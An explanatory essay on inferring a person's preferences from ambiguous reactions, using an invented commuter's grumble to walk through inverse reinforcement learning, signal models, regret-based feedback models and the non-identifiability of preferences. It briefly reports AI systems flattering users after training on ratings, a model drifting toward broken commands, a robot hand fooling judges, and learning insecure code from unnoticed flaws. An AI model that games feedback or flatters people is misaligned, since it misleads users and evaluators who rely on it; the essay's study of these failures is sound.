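# Inferring what a person prefers from ambiguous signs of pleasure and displeasure

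## What a grumble can mean, and the three questions it raises

Preference inference is the attempt to work out what a person wants from what she does and says. Economists infer preferences from purchases, relatives infer them for patients who can no longer speak, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) infer them from the ratings, choices and complaints of the people who use their systems. A preference, in the broad sense that covers these cases, is a person's favouring of one outcome over another. Researchers disagree about whether this favouring is a pattern of choice, a feeling, a judgement, or an interpretation that observers place on her. The disagreement hardly matters when someone picks the cheaper of two identical kettles, but it does when her behaviour suggests conflicting preferences, as when she complains about a thing and then accepts it.

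In an invented case, Nora has a seat on a nine o'clock train. Her software assistant, which has access to her calendar and tickets, moves her to one at seven. She reads the notice and says "great, up at six again". She could change the booking back, but she doesn't, and she takes the seven o'clock train. The assistant will book trains for her again next week. Did she want the earlier train?

A signal is any behaviour that an observer takes as evidence of preference, such as a choice, a complaint, a facial expression or a rating. Nora has given two signals, and neither necessarily shows what she prefers. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) object to relying on what people say they prefer, because people often do not state what they really want. They object equally to relying on what people do, because that assumes people choose rationally, and supposedly irrelevant changes in how a choice is laid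 out can alter what they choose. Here the layout favoured the earlier train, because it was the default and Nora had to act to get out of it.

### Seven readings of one remark

A reading is a complete account of a behaviour, giving both what the person prefers and why she behaved as she did. At least seven readings fit Nora's behaviour.

1. She dislikes the outcome. She would rather have the nine o'clock train, and she took the earlier one because undoing a booking is a nuisance.
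2. She likes the outcome and dislikes its cost. She wants to arrive early, thinks it worth the lost sleep, and complains about the lost sleep.
3. She has mixed feelings. She wants the early arrival and she wants the sleep, and she has never settled which she wants more.
4. She grumbles by habit. The earlier train suits her, and she says something of the kind about any morning with an alarm in it.
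5. She grumbles for effect. The earlier train pleases her; the complaint earns some sympathy, or keeps a colleague from noticing how keen she is on the trip.
6. She minds that the assistant decided for her. Left alone, she would have picked the same train.
7. She is wrong about the facts. She believes the nine o'clock train will get her there in time, and it will not.

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, describes a case like that of the mistaken Nora, in which Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and believe that the can contains it. False beliefs distort complaints as well as purchases. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose that developers first model what human evaluators believe an AI system did, then interpret the evaluators'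 feedback on it.

The right response depends on which reading is correct. If Nora dislikes the outcome, the assistant should put her back on the nine o'clock. If she resents only the alarm, or grumbles by habit or for effect, it should leave the booking alone. If she minds that the assistant decided for her, it should ask beforehand. If she has the timetable wrong, it should correct her. If she has mixed feelings, it is less clear what the assistant should do.

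Nora's later behaviour would distinguish some of these explanations. Suppose the assistant makes the same change next week but adds a button that reverses it free with one tap. Nora will press it if she dislikes early trains and was only avoiding the nuisance of changing back, but not if she grumbles by habit or thinks the early arrival is worth the lost sleep. The assistant could also ask before making the change. If she was bothered that it had decided for her, she should stop grumbling even though the train is still early. To tell whether she resents the lost sleep or complains about alarms by habit, the assistant could find a faster train that gets her in early without a six o'clock alarm. Resentment of the lost sleep should then disappear, while a habit of complaining should continue even with the alarm at half past seven. Testing whether the grumble is a performance would mean finding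 out whether she grumbles when alone, which is hard because an assistant that can hear her is itself an audience.

Each of these tests can mislead. If Nora minds the deciding, she may press the button in protest and look as if she dislikes the train. If she is hiding her pleasure, she may also press it when the colleague is watching. Some pairs of readings look the same on every test. Nora may have mixed feelings, or she may have weighed the cost and accepted it. If the pull of arriving early happens to win each time, she will keep the train, curse the alarm and say afterwards that she is glad she went in both cases, even though she has a ranking only in the second. A performance can also become a habit, since someone who once complained for sympathy may keep complaining when no one is listening.

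The hardest case is a pair of possible Noras who seem easy to tell apart at first. One dislikes the earlier train but never undoes an arrangement, whether that would take one tap or none, and if the assistant asks, she says "it's fine" because she hates to make a fuss. The other likes the earlier train, grumbles by habit, and says "it's fine" because it is. For every new test, some further quirk would make the first Nora behave like the second. Each added quirk makes the account of her more contrived, and most people would reject it at some point. Whether they would have any reason beyond taste for rejecting it is a separate question.

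### Policies, planners and reward functions

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) defines the terms AI researchers use for this situation. A policy is the full description of what a person would do in every situation. Nora's policy includes her grumble, and also what she would do with the button, in the empty room, and on a morning when the trains are on strike. A reward function gives each outcome or action a number for how much the person prefers it, from −1 to 1 in the paper. A planner is the process, rational or not, that turns a reward function into a policy, and it includes all of Nora's good sense, laziness and bias. If *p* is the planner, *R* the reward function and *π* the policy, then *p*(*R*) = *π*, and any pair (*p*, *R*) for which this holds is compatible with the policy.

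A reading of Nora pairs the values she places on the trains with a planner that turns those values into behavior. On the first reading, the earlier train might be worth −0.3 to her and the later one 0.2, with a planner that voices displeasure and leaves existing bookings alone. On the habit reading, the earlier train might be worth 0.4 and the later one 0.2, with a planner that attaches a grumble to every alarm. The figures are made up, but the structure is real. The two readings rank the trains in opposite order, and their planners differ in a way that compensates, so both predict that Nora will be on the platform, grumbling.

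Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward function from observed behaviour. (In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system receives rewards and learns which actions earn more of them.) Only the behaviour is known. The reward function and the planner, which is how the person chooses actions in light of the rewards, are both unknown. Most methods therefore fix the planner in advance by assuming that the person acts optimally, or does so apart from random slips. Nora could have switched back and did not, so a strict assumption of optimal action implies that she wanted the earlier train, but it does little to explain why she complained.

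The assistant tries to learn Nora's reward function rather than copy her behaviour, because copying her would only teach it to grumble and catch trains. *What is ambitious value learning?* observes that imitation can at best match human performance, whereas a system that has learned what people care about might bring it about more capably than they could. The drawback, which the essay also notes, is that the system then maximises an explicit function, including any errors in it.

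Developers use a different method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to train chatbots. People compare or rate a model's answers, and developers fit a second model (the reward model) that predicts those judgements as a score, then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. Lambert writes in *The Nature of Preferences* that learning a reward model is closely related to inverse reinforcement learning, and that the literature on human feedback seldom mentions it. Both methods rely on a signal model, an assumption about how likely each signal is, given each preference the person might have. One crude signal model is that a person who dislikes an answer will probably rate it badly.

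### Why training on reactions requires a view of them

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the changes included an additional reward signal drawn from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company argued, sensibly, that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A thumbs-up is weaker evidence that something went right, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers for reasons that have little to do with whether the answers serve them. The episode is imperfect evidence against the ratings, since OpenAI had changed several things at once and called its own diagnosis early. Still, the company released the update partly because a trial with a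 small number of users had seemed to show that they liked the model. It wrote afterwards that it was "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly".

A thumbs-down is at least a deliberate verdict. Nora's remark is more like the feedback that Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, collects from its users. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor turns users' responses to its coding model, Composer, into rewards and releases a retrained version as often as every five hours. In one comparison, the retrained model's edits survived in users' code 2.28% more, and users sent "dissatisfied" follow-up messages 3.13% less. Cursor can't measure dissatisfaction directly, so to count those messages it must first have decided which follow-ups express it, which is the same problem as interpreting Nora's grumble but on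 a much larger scale.

A developer cannot avoid the problem by leaving doubtful signals out of the reward, because that gives them a weight of zero. An assistant that gives Nora's grumble a weight of zero has in effect adopted the habit reading. Composer's training shows the same problem with commands instead of complaints. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command. Because a discarded example could never bring a negative reward, training then pushed Composer towards issuing broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail.

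Nor does it help to hand the job to a more perceptive system. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) explores methods that use the content of a user's message as well as its polarity, that is, whether it is positive or negative. If the user asks for more detail, the developers train the model to give a more detailed answer to the original question. Nora's remark shows both the appeal of this and the trouble with it. Its first word is praise, its tone is complaint, and its content concerns the hour and leaves the train out altogether. (Faces raise the same difficulty: *DQN-TAMER* (2018), which tried facial expressions as feedback for a learning agent, warned that a classifier's errors would lead the agent to take positive feedback for negative and the reverse.)

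*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) removes the separate labelling step. In its example a user wants a bare yes or no to the question whether water is wet, the model answers with a sentence, and the user complains. The method then takes each word of the original answer and compares how probable the model finds it with the complaint in view and without:

log P(word | question, complaint, earlier words) − log P(word | question, earlier words)

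Training discourages words for which the difference is negative and reinforces words for which it is positive. For a complaint this plain, the correction is likely to be good. With "great, up at six again", the result depends on how the model already interprets sarcasm. If the remark lowers the probability of booking early trains, training will steer the assistant away from them. It will then treat the remark as dislike, even though no one specified that interpretation. A decade earlier, *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) made the general point that this kind of learning requires developers to build in assumptions, knowingly or not, about how preferences relate to observations.

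### Three questions

"Nobody can tell what she really wants" is a natural thing to say about Nora, and it might be an answer to any of three questions:

1. Which reading is right?
2. Could any amount of behaviour show which reading is right?
3. Is there a fact for the behaviour to show?

People constantly judge which reading of a grumble is right, and they often judge well. Nora's sister could probably tell from the tone alone. *Is my result wrong?* considers why behaviour seems to reveal preference: one person estimates what another wants by watching her, the other often agrees with the estimate, and it helps to predict what she does next. The essay replies that humans have "empathy modules" that produce these estimates. If so, the sister's success depends partly on this built-in help, and it does not follow that an observer without any could learn what Nora prefers from the grumble, or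 even from a lifetime of grumbles.

Whether behaviour could ever be enough is a question of identifiability, which means whether unlimited data of a given kind could settle the answer under stated assumptions. On the podcast AXRP (2020), Daniel Filan asked a guest who had tried to learn planner and reward function together how anyone could distinguish a person who acts perfectly on one set of preferences from a person who acts perfectly badly on the opposite set. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that no amount of observed behaviour can do this without a normative assumption, which is an assumption about what counts as a preference or a mistake that behaviour alone cannot supply. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that when two theories in physics make identical predictions, no data will ever shift their relative probability, but this makes no practical difference because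 either theory can be used for prediction. The difference does matter to an assistant, because two readings that predict the same grumbles can lead it to put Nora on different trains.

People who work on this problem disagree about whether there is any fact about what a person prefers. De Font-Reaulx takes values to be psychological facts and defines a person's valuation of an outcome as how she would judge it if she encountered it, so Nora has a valuation even of trains she has never thought about. Armstrong (2019), in *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, holds that the statement that someone has certain preferences is an interpretation people choose for some purpose, and "is not a fact about the world". Lambert notes that learning from human feedback assumes that preferences exist in some form, which some behavioural economists have denied. A comment on *We don't know our own values*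 remarks that anyone who claims to be "learning about" something strongly implies that there is a fact of the matter and that her beliefs are converging on it, though that is only evidence about how people talk.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the next. Nora's behaviour might not be enough to show which train she prefers even if there is a fact about it, just as there is a fact about how many people stood on the platform on a morning when nobody counted. Her preference would then be unknown. If there were no single correct answer, her preference would be indeterminate, and the aim would be to find the most useful reading of her behaviour rather than the right one. Some readings might still be much more useful than others. The answer may also depend on why her behaviour is ambiguous. If she is hiding her pleasure, she seems to have a definite preference and a reason to conceal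 it. If she has mixed feelings, she may not yet have an overall preference between the two trains, and an assistant that asks which she wants could prompt her to form one.

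## The view that a grumble is noisy evidence of a hidden preference

Suppose that Nora does have a preference between the two trains, whether or not she could put it into words. Interpreting her grumble is then a statistical problem. Either she is pleased with the seven o'clock train or she is not, and each state makes some remarks more likely than others. An observer who knows roughly how much more likely can use her remark to estimate whether she is pleased. She need not be candid, or even sensible, for this to work. A woman who complains about things she likes is no worse a source of evidence than one who praises them, as long as the observer knows which she is. Similarly, a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high is as useful as an accurate one to somebody who knows about the error.

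The approach also explains why Nora's sister reads her better than a stranger does. The sister has heard hundreds of these complaints and seen what came of them, so she has a fair idea of how often Nora complains about things she likes. The approach explains, too, how two people can hear the same remark, reason correctly and still disagree. They may have started with different views of how likely Nora was to want the train, or of how she talks when she wants something, and they can look for evidence on either point.

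### Three kinds of grumbler

Bayes' rule is the standard way of working back from a sign to its cause. For Nora it is

P(pleased | grumble) = P(grumble | pleased) × P(pleased) ÷ P(grumble)

where the vertical bar means "given". P(pleased) is the prior, the probability that she is pleased before she has said anything. The left-hand side is the posterior, the same probability once the assistant has heard her. P(grumble | pleased) comes from the signal model, and so does P(grumble | displeased), which the assistant needs in order to work out P(grumble), the total chance of a grumble from either state.

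In this invented example, the assistant's prior probability that Nora is pleased is 0.7. If she is a plain speaker, she might grumble with probability 0.4 when pleased, because it is still six in the morning, and 0.8 when displeased. The probability that she is pleased and grumbles is 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28, and the probability that she is displeased and grumbles is 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. After one grumble, the posterior probability that she is pleased is 0.28 ÷ 0.52, or about 0.54, which is only slightly better than even.

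If she is a habitual grumbler, who complains with probability 0.8 either way, the posterior stays at 0.70. Now suppose that she hides her pleasure. She covers her keenness on a trip by complaining about it, and goes quiet when she is really put out, so that she grumbles with probability 0.6 when pleased and 0.3 when displeased. The same words now raise the probability that she is pleased to 0.82. Her silence is evidence too, and it also points in different directions for different Noras:

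| What the assistant assumes | Chance of a grumble if pleased | Chance of a grumble if displeased | Probability she is pleased, after a grumble | Probability she is pleased, after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain speaker | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| Habitual grumbler | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Hides her pleasure | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Equal weight on all three | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.72 |

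In the bottom row, an assistant that doesn't know which kind of grumbler it serves starts at 0.70 and ends at 0.69, so the grumble gives it almost no information about the train. It learns a little more about Nora, since the probability that she grumbles by habit rises from a third to 0.44. A defender of the statistical view would not count this against the view, because an assistant that doesn't know how Nora talks shouldn't draw a confident conclusion from her grumble.

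### From rewards to probabilities

The 0.4 and the 0.8 have to come from somewhere. Researchers who infer reward functions seldom guess such figures one at a time. Mostly they use the Boltzmann choice model, in which the probability of an option rises with the exponential of its reward:

P(option) = exp(β × reward of that option) ÷ the sum of exp(β × reward) over all the options

The number β sets how reliably the person picks what she prefers. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she comes to choose the best option almost every time. In between, she makes mistakes that lose a little reward more often than mistakes that lose a lot, which is surely closer to how people behave than strict optimality is. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) also derive the Boltzmann formula in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They consider someone who settles for an option whose reward is, on average,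 within some margin of the best. Of all the patterns of choice that fit this description, the formula gives the one with maximum entropy, meaning the one that assumes least beyond it.

We can apply the formula to Nora's decision to leave the booking alone. In the earlier example, the early train has a value of 0.4 and the later one 0.2 if she is pleased, and −0.3 and 0.2 if she is not. With β = 5, Nora keeps the early train with probability 0.73 if she is pleased and 0.08 if she is not. She is therefore nearly ten times as likely to keep it if she is pleased, so an assistant that put the probability that she is pleased at 0.54 after a plain speaker's grumble should now raise it to 0.92.

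But that calculation leaves out the trouble of changing back, since Nora would have to find the booking and undo it. If that trouble makes changing back worth 0.4 less to her on the same scale, a displeased Nora keeps the train with probability 0.38 and a pleased one with probability 0.95, and the posterior is only 0.75. Her observed behaviour is the same in both calculations, so the difference between 0.92 and 0.75 comes entirely from what the assistant assumed about her options.

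### Words, corrections and silence as choices

The question of what else the person could have done is central to Jeon and colleagues' framework, reward-rational implicit choice. They treat any behaviour, whether or not it is deliberate feedback, as an approximately rational choice from a set of options, which often nobody lists. The observer first specifies what the person could have done instead, then matches each of those options with a course of events, because a reward function assigns a value to what happens and cannot directly evaluate a sentence or a shove.

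When a person switches a robot off, she chooses to have it stay where it is rather than carry on, so the robot should infer that she considered what it was about to do worse than standing still. Similarly, when she pushes the robot's arm, she chooses that push from all the ones she could have given. Even a clean carpet is evidence, because if people could have walked across it and it shows no wear, they have presumably been walking around it.

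Words work in the same way. A robot that never moves has obeyed the instruction "Do not go into the water", but a person who wanted it to stay still would have told it to. Nora could have said "put me back on the nine", which is no longer than what she did say, so her not saying it is some evidence that she did not want it. Jeon and colleagues extend the point to the choice between kinds of feedback, which they call meta-choice. For example, someone who turns a robot off has also chosen not to correct it or talk to it. Nora could have undone the booking but commented instead, which favours the reading that she accepts the train and resents the alarm.

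Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people rewarded and punished a robot according to how well it did relative to their expectations. They propose reading a punishment as a preference for the behaviour the person had expected, whereas a simple learner would attach a negative number to whatever it had just done. On this account, Nora's grumble suggests that she preferred the train she thought she was getting to the seven o'clock. If she had been dreading a five o'clock train, she might have responded to the same notice with thanks.

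To combine several signals, the observer multiplies their likelihoods. This is valid if the signals are independent once the reward is fixed, but Nora's may well not be. If she hates making a fuss, that trait leads her both to keep the train and to mutter about it, and an assistant that multiplies the two likelihoods counts one fact twice. The observer also has to guess which options she had, and Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong guess can lead it to infer a worse reward function. If Nora never noticed that she could undo the booking, for example, she did not choose to leave it alone.

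### A nod in Bulgaria

The inference is therefore only as good as the signal model. Knox's *Models of human preference for learning in sequential tasks* illustrates this with a customer who responds to offers of service by nodding or shaking their head. An observer who takes a nod for yes and a shake for no concludes that the customer wants a swimming trip for their child and not an oil change. But the customer is in Bulgaria, where a nod can mean no, and wants the reverse. The observer saw the movements correctly and reasoned correctly from the wrong signal model, so watching more nods would only increase the observer's confidence in the wrong conclusion.

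An assistant with the wrong model of how a person grumbles can become confident of something false. Suppose Nora likes early trains but grumbles by habit, and she grumbles about ten of them in a row. An assistant that takes her for a plain speaker halves the odds ten times and ends with a probability of about 0.002 that she likes early trains. An assistant that gives equal weight at the start to the three kinds of grumbler, and assumes she stays the same kind throughout, ends at 0.55. It has nearly ruled out the possibility that she hides her pleasure, but it cannot tell whether she dislikes early trains or likes them and grumbles by habit. Doubt about the signal model therefore protects the assistant from confident error, but it also means the assistant learns very little. Jeon and colleagues concede that a robot with the wrong model of a person may do more harm by adapting to her than by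 following a reward function that a designer wrote by hand.

An obvious remedy is to learn the signal model as well. Evans and colleagues tried a version of this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, posted in 2015 and published in 2016. They wrote human failings such as false beliefs and inconsistency over time into the model, and inferred the failings along with the preferences. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah and colleagues, 2019) used a neural network to learn the planner from behaviour, to avoid naming the failings in advance. This method still needed either some tasks whose rewards were already known or a person who was not too far from optimal.

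Nora's assistant could take a similar approach by counting how often she grumbles about trains she booked herself. On the figures above, a plain speaker would do so four times in ten and a habitual grumbler eight times in ten, so a few months of bookings would show which she is. This works only if Nora wants the trains she books. That is reasonable, but the assistant has to assume it, and the problems of identifiability begin with that assumption.

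People also change, and most signal models leave this out. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, studied this omission with simulated people. In their simplest case, a person has two actions, one of which usually yields an apple and the other a banana. She doesn't yet know which does which, so her first choice reveals nothing about her tastes. Her second does, because she repeats the action if she liked the fruit and switches if she didn't. This is true even when the actions don't affect which fruit arrives, although an experienced person's choices would then reveal nothing about her tastes. Similarly, whether Nora takes an early train again after trying one may reveal more about her preferences than her tenth such trip does.

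Ignoring the change made the observer's inferences much worse. In a five-by-five grid with 25 possible reward functions, a blind guess has a 4% chance of being right. Giles and Chan found that an observer who mistook a learning person for an experienced one, or the other way round, had barely improved on 4% after 181 demonstrations. An observer who modelled the person as learning, but was wrong about the details of how she learned, still did well in most cases. Some errors in a signal model evidently matter far more than others, and perhaps identifying the kind of grumbler matters more than getting the 0.4 and the 0.8 right.

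A different problem arises when a company trains one assistant on everybody's grumbles, because people can mean different things by the same grumble and the data doesn't record which. Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Preference Learning in Alignment*, calls such missing facts hidden context and argues that ordinary preference learning does not average over them as one would hope. In his example, the average value of an option rises steadily along a range, but options in the upper part are worth twice their average value in half of the contexts and nothing in the other half. The score that preference learning produces peaks just before this upper part.

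The method in effect counts how many rivals each option beats, and an option that everyone finds decent beats more rivals than one that half of them love and half cannot use. An assistant whose users either love or hate early trains may learn to put everyone on the eight o'clock train. Hadfield-Menell and his collaborators propose a reward model that gives a spread of values for each option instead of a single score, so that developers can tell from a wide spread that something is missing from their data.

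### Summed reward and regret

A signal model must also specify what the person is reacting to. To train a system on human judgements, developers often show people two short stretches of behaviour and ask which is better. The usual model adds up the rewards along each stretch and puts the difference between the totals into the Boltzmann formula. Knox (2023), in *Your RLHF fine-tuning is Secretly Applying a Regret Preference*, objects with the example of a grid in which the aim is to reach a goal quickly, so every step loses one point. Two stretches of equal length have the same total, so the model predicts that people will choose each equally often, but people strongly tend to prefer the stretch that follows the shortest route to the goal.

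His alternative is regret, which measures how far a stretch of behaviour falls short of the best that was possible. Where every action has a certain result,

regret = best achievable total from the start − (rewards along the stretch + best achievable total from where it ends)

Suppose the goal is five steps away, so the best achievable total is −5. Three steps straight towards it earn −3 and leave two to go, for a total of −5 and a regret of 0. Three steps that end six steps from the goal also earn −3, but the best achievable total is then −9, so the regret is 4. When outcomes depend on chance, Knox computes regret from the quality of each decision at the time the person made it, so a bad bet adds regret even if it wins.

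The difference matters for Nora. Suppose the nine o'clock train would make her miss a meeting, so the booking was the best one available. If people react to summed reward, her grumble reflects how unpleasant the morning is, including the alarm. If they react to regret, she has nothing to grumble about, so a grumble would be evidence that a better train existed. An assistant that assumes she is reacting to regret when she is reacting to summed reward will undo a booking she would have made herself.

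The evidence favours regret, at least in small games. Knox and his collaborators collected 1,812 preferences from people who had learned a delivery game, and found that the regret model predicted held-out preferences better than the summed-reward model did. They also ran simulations on 100 randomly generated tasks, using each model both to generate preferences and to interpret them. The model that had generated a set of preferences recovered better reward functions from it than the other model did. In theory, perfectly consistent preferences based on summed reward can fail to determine the reward function, because they show only which total is larger. A little noise helps, because how often people get a comparison wrong shows how close the totals are.

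If the usual model is mistaken, it is unclear why developers have trained successful chatbots with it. Knox hypothesizes that annotators give preferences based on regret and that engineers apply a regret model without knowing it. In chatbot training, each stretch is a single reply, and the system learns to give the reply with the highest score without looking further ahead. That procedure makes sense if the score measures how good a decision the reply was. If the score measures reward, the procedure makes sense only on the arbitrary assumption that the rest of the conversation doesn't matter. If he is right, developers misunderstood their signal model but still had a workable method, which is a reason to doubt that a mistaken model must ruin the inference.

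### What people expect the machine to do

Regret compares a decision with the best continuation, on the assumption that the machine will behave perfectly afterwards, but the people judging it may expect less. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, describe a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long one inland. A labeller who trusts the car prefers the cliff road, and one who doesn't prefers the inland road, though both want to arrive quickly and safely. Dandekar and colleagues propose a signal model that replaces the best continuation with the one the labeller believes the machine will follow.

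To find out whether such beliefs affect real preferences, Dandekar and colleagues recruited 259 people online and randomly divided them into three groups. One group watched a video of a simulated car that drove well and overtook safely. Another watched the car drift across lanes and crash. A control group saw no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips of legal driving, each pair showing one faster drive and one more careful one.

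After attention checks and balancing, each of the three groups had 46 people. The groups differed overall (p = 0.033), and in pairwise tests the people who had seen the crashes gave more cautious answers than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If one person were picked at random from each of these two groups, the person who had seen the crashes would be more cautious than the other 31 percentage points more often than they would be less cautious.

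But neither group differed significantly from the control group. The researchers also dropped more than a hundred participants and counted only answers given with extremely high confidence. The study is decent evidence that people's beliefs about a machine can shift their verdicts on it, though its evidence for the size of that shift is weak when nobody has shown them a crash.

In one simulation, misjudging how often an agent moved at random could lower the average score. Artificial labellers judged an agent that had to cross a seven-by-seven grid with a prize of 200 points at the goal and a loss of 200 at two cliff squares. The agent made random moves at a rate that the labellers might misjudge. When it moved at random half the time, labels from someone who thought it perfect led to an average score of −8.45, against −7.36 when the labeller knew the true rate. When the agent was perfect,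 the score fell from 7.92 to 3.47 if the labeller expected random moves half the time. But when the agent moved at random a tenth of the time, the best result came from labellers who assumed it was perfect, not from those who knew the true rate.

Nora also has beliefs about her assistant. If she thinks it treats silence as permission, she may grumble about a train she likes for fear of being put on the five o'clock next time. Her grumble is then partly a reaction to this morning and partly an attempt to manage the assistant, which will misread it if its signal model covers only the reaction. Hadfield-Menell observes more generally that annotators whose preferences are pooled have an incentive to misstate them to influence the result.

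### Training people to fit the model

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, current version April 2026) studies how to reduce disagreement between the signal model and people by influencing the people rather than changing the model. Subjects learned a delivery game in which a van loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Because the researchers had taught everyone these values, they could check each preference against a known reward function.

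They first put extra figures on the screen while subjects compared pairs of routes. Of the subjects, 39 saw each route's summed reward, 43 saw its regret, and 42 saw neither. No one told them to use the figures. Each group that saw a statistic shifted its preferences towards it, and in both cases the shift was unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01). This method doesn't help outside the laboratory, because anyone who could display the figures would already know the reward function that the exercise is meant to discover.

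For the second intervention, training, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught ten people to calculate summed reward and ten to calculate regret, and left ten untrained. Each person judged 50 pairs. Training again brought people closer to the model they had learned (p < 0.01), but it was less successful at producing good reward functions. Preferences from people trained in regret led to near-optimal driving more often than those from untrained people, but preferences from people trained in summed reward did comparatively poorly, even though these people had conformed to the model they were taught.

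A follow-up trained people on the van game and then tested them on an unfamiliar game with a spaceship. Summed-reward training carried over to the new game, but regret training did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue, because regret is harder to calculate and the people trained in it reported more trouble concentrating. Regret training also had less room for improvement, because untrained people already fit the regret model more closely than people trained in summed reward fit the summed-reward model. The third intervention changed just the wording of the question, and its effects were significant only for some target models in some settings.

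The researchers say they aim to change how people express their preferences without changing the underlying reward function. This is credible in the game, where the values were part of the rules. It would be much harder to establish with Nora, because no one has taught her a reward function that her answers could be checked against. If an assistant asked her to grumble only when she would rather have had another train, her grumbles might track her preferences very well after a month. Or she might have got used to early trains while she was learning to complain about them properly.

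### What the evaluator thinks happened

Lang and Forré instead make the signal model richer. They have in mind cases like an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball, but the judges believed it was holding the ball and gave their approval. A model of that belief would let developers treat the approval as evidence that the judges wanted the hand to grasp the ball, not just to appear in front of it.

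In their theory a person cares about a number of features, and her reward function gives each feature a weight. Each course of events contains each feature to some degree, and what she sees leads her to believe that it contains them to some degree, not always the same one. Her feedback follows the belief:

feedback = the sum, over all features, of believed strength × weight

In their worked example, a child called Alice hears four stories and scores them. The stories vary in four features: rule-breaking, non-linear telling, scariness and a moral lesson. A story with rule-breaking and a moral gets −3, a non-linear story with a moral gets 1, and a scary story with a moral gets 0. The last story, with non-linear telling at strength 3 and a moral at strength 2, gets 4. These scores give four equations in four unknowns, and the only solution is −2 for rule-breaking, 2 for non-linear telling, 1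 for scariness and −1 for moral lessons. Four reactions are therefore enough to work out what Alice wants from any story, provided that she cares about only these features and the researchers know how strongly she perceives each one.

In a companion example where this fails, an evaluator scores blocks of computer code and doesn't notice that one contains a security flaw. Because she never perceives the flaw, its weight is multiplied by zero in every equation, so her feedback is compatible with any weight, even a positive one. A system could learn from such feedback to write insecure code on purpose. Lang and Forré define the remaining ambiguity as the set of all changes to the inferred values of the system's behavior that would leave all the evaluator's feedback unchanged.

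The ambiguity disappears if the combinations of features she believes she sees, across everything she judges, are varied enough that adding and subtracting them can produce every combination that can really occur. In the code example, one more block with a flaw she notices is enough, even though she still misses the flaw in the other block. An assumption can also replace an observation. With only three of the stories, the researchers can't determine Alice's weight for scariness unless they already know that a child's liking for scary stories is the exact opposite of her liking for morals.

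This applies to the Nora who has the timetable wrong. Suppose there are two features, lost sleep and arriving on time. Nora believes that the nine o'clock would also have got her there on time, so she sees only lost sleep in the change, and her reaction is worth −1. An assistant that ignores her belief spreads the −1 over both features and may conclude that she cares little about punctuality. One that models her belief attributes all of it to lost sleep and correctly concludes nothing about punctuality. To learn about that, it would need to see whether she grumbled on a morning when she knew that the later train would get her there late.

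Lang and Forré's results are theoretical and were not tested on people. Their approach also requires developers to know in advance which features the evaluator has in mind, how strongly each is present, and how strongly she believes it is present. They recognise that nobody knows all this about a real evaluator, and show that a more flexible model will do instead, provided that it can represent everything the true model can and that no ambiguity remains in it. The flexible model has at least as much ambiguity as the true one, so developers who know less about the evaluator may need more varied feedback from her. Lang and Forré still assume that her feedback adds up her weights correctly, however mistaken her beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof concerns an observer who cannot assume that either.

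## The argument that behaviour alone cannot fix a preference

Suppose the assistant knew what Nora would do in every possible situation, including what she would say about each train and how she would answer each question about it. Suppose it also knew how the world would respond to everything she did. It could then learn nothing more by watching her. Armstrong and Mindermann, whose paper appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2018, prove that even with all this knowledge, the assistant could not work out her preferences without an assumption about how well she pursues what she wants.

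Formally, the assistant knows Nora's policy *π* and has to find the planner *p* and reward function *R* that describe her, given only that *p*(*R*) = *π*. The policy assigns one action to each situation. A situation can include past events, so Nora still has a policy if she grumbles only at her third early train in a week.

### A planner for every reward function

The theorem is that for any policy *π* and any reward function *R*, some planner turns *R* into *π*. To prove this, let *p* be the planner that returns *π* whatever reward function it receives. Then *p*(*R*) = *π*. Nora's behaviour is therefore compatible with her hating the seven o'clock train, loving it, or caring only about the colour of the seats.

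Suppose Nora can only prefer early trains or late ones, and can only keep the early booking or change it back. A planner must specify what she would do given each taste, so there are four possible planners.

| Planner | If she likes early trains | If she likes late trains |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Keeps the booking | Changes it back |
| Perverse | Changes it back | Keeps the booking |
| Always keeps | Keeps the booking | Keeps the booking |
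| Always changes | Changes it back | Changes it back |

Nora keeps the booking. Four of the eight combinations predict this, and in two of those four she likes early trains. An assistant that gave every combination equal weight can now rule out half of them, but it has learned nothing about her taste. The same is true for any finite number of tastes and policies, because the same share of planners would turn each reward function into the policy the assistant observed.

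More observation does not help, because a planner is a rule for what Nora would do under every possible reward function, and she has only one. The sensible planner and the one that always keeps the booking differ in what she would have done if her tastes had been different, which no one can observe.

In terms of probability, the assistant needs to know how likely the policy is given each reward function:

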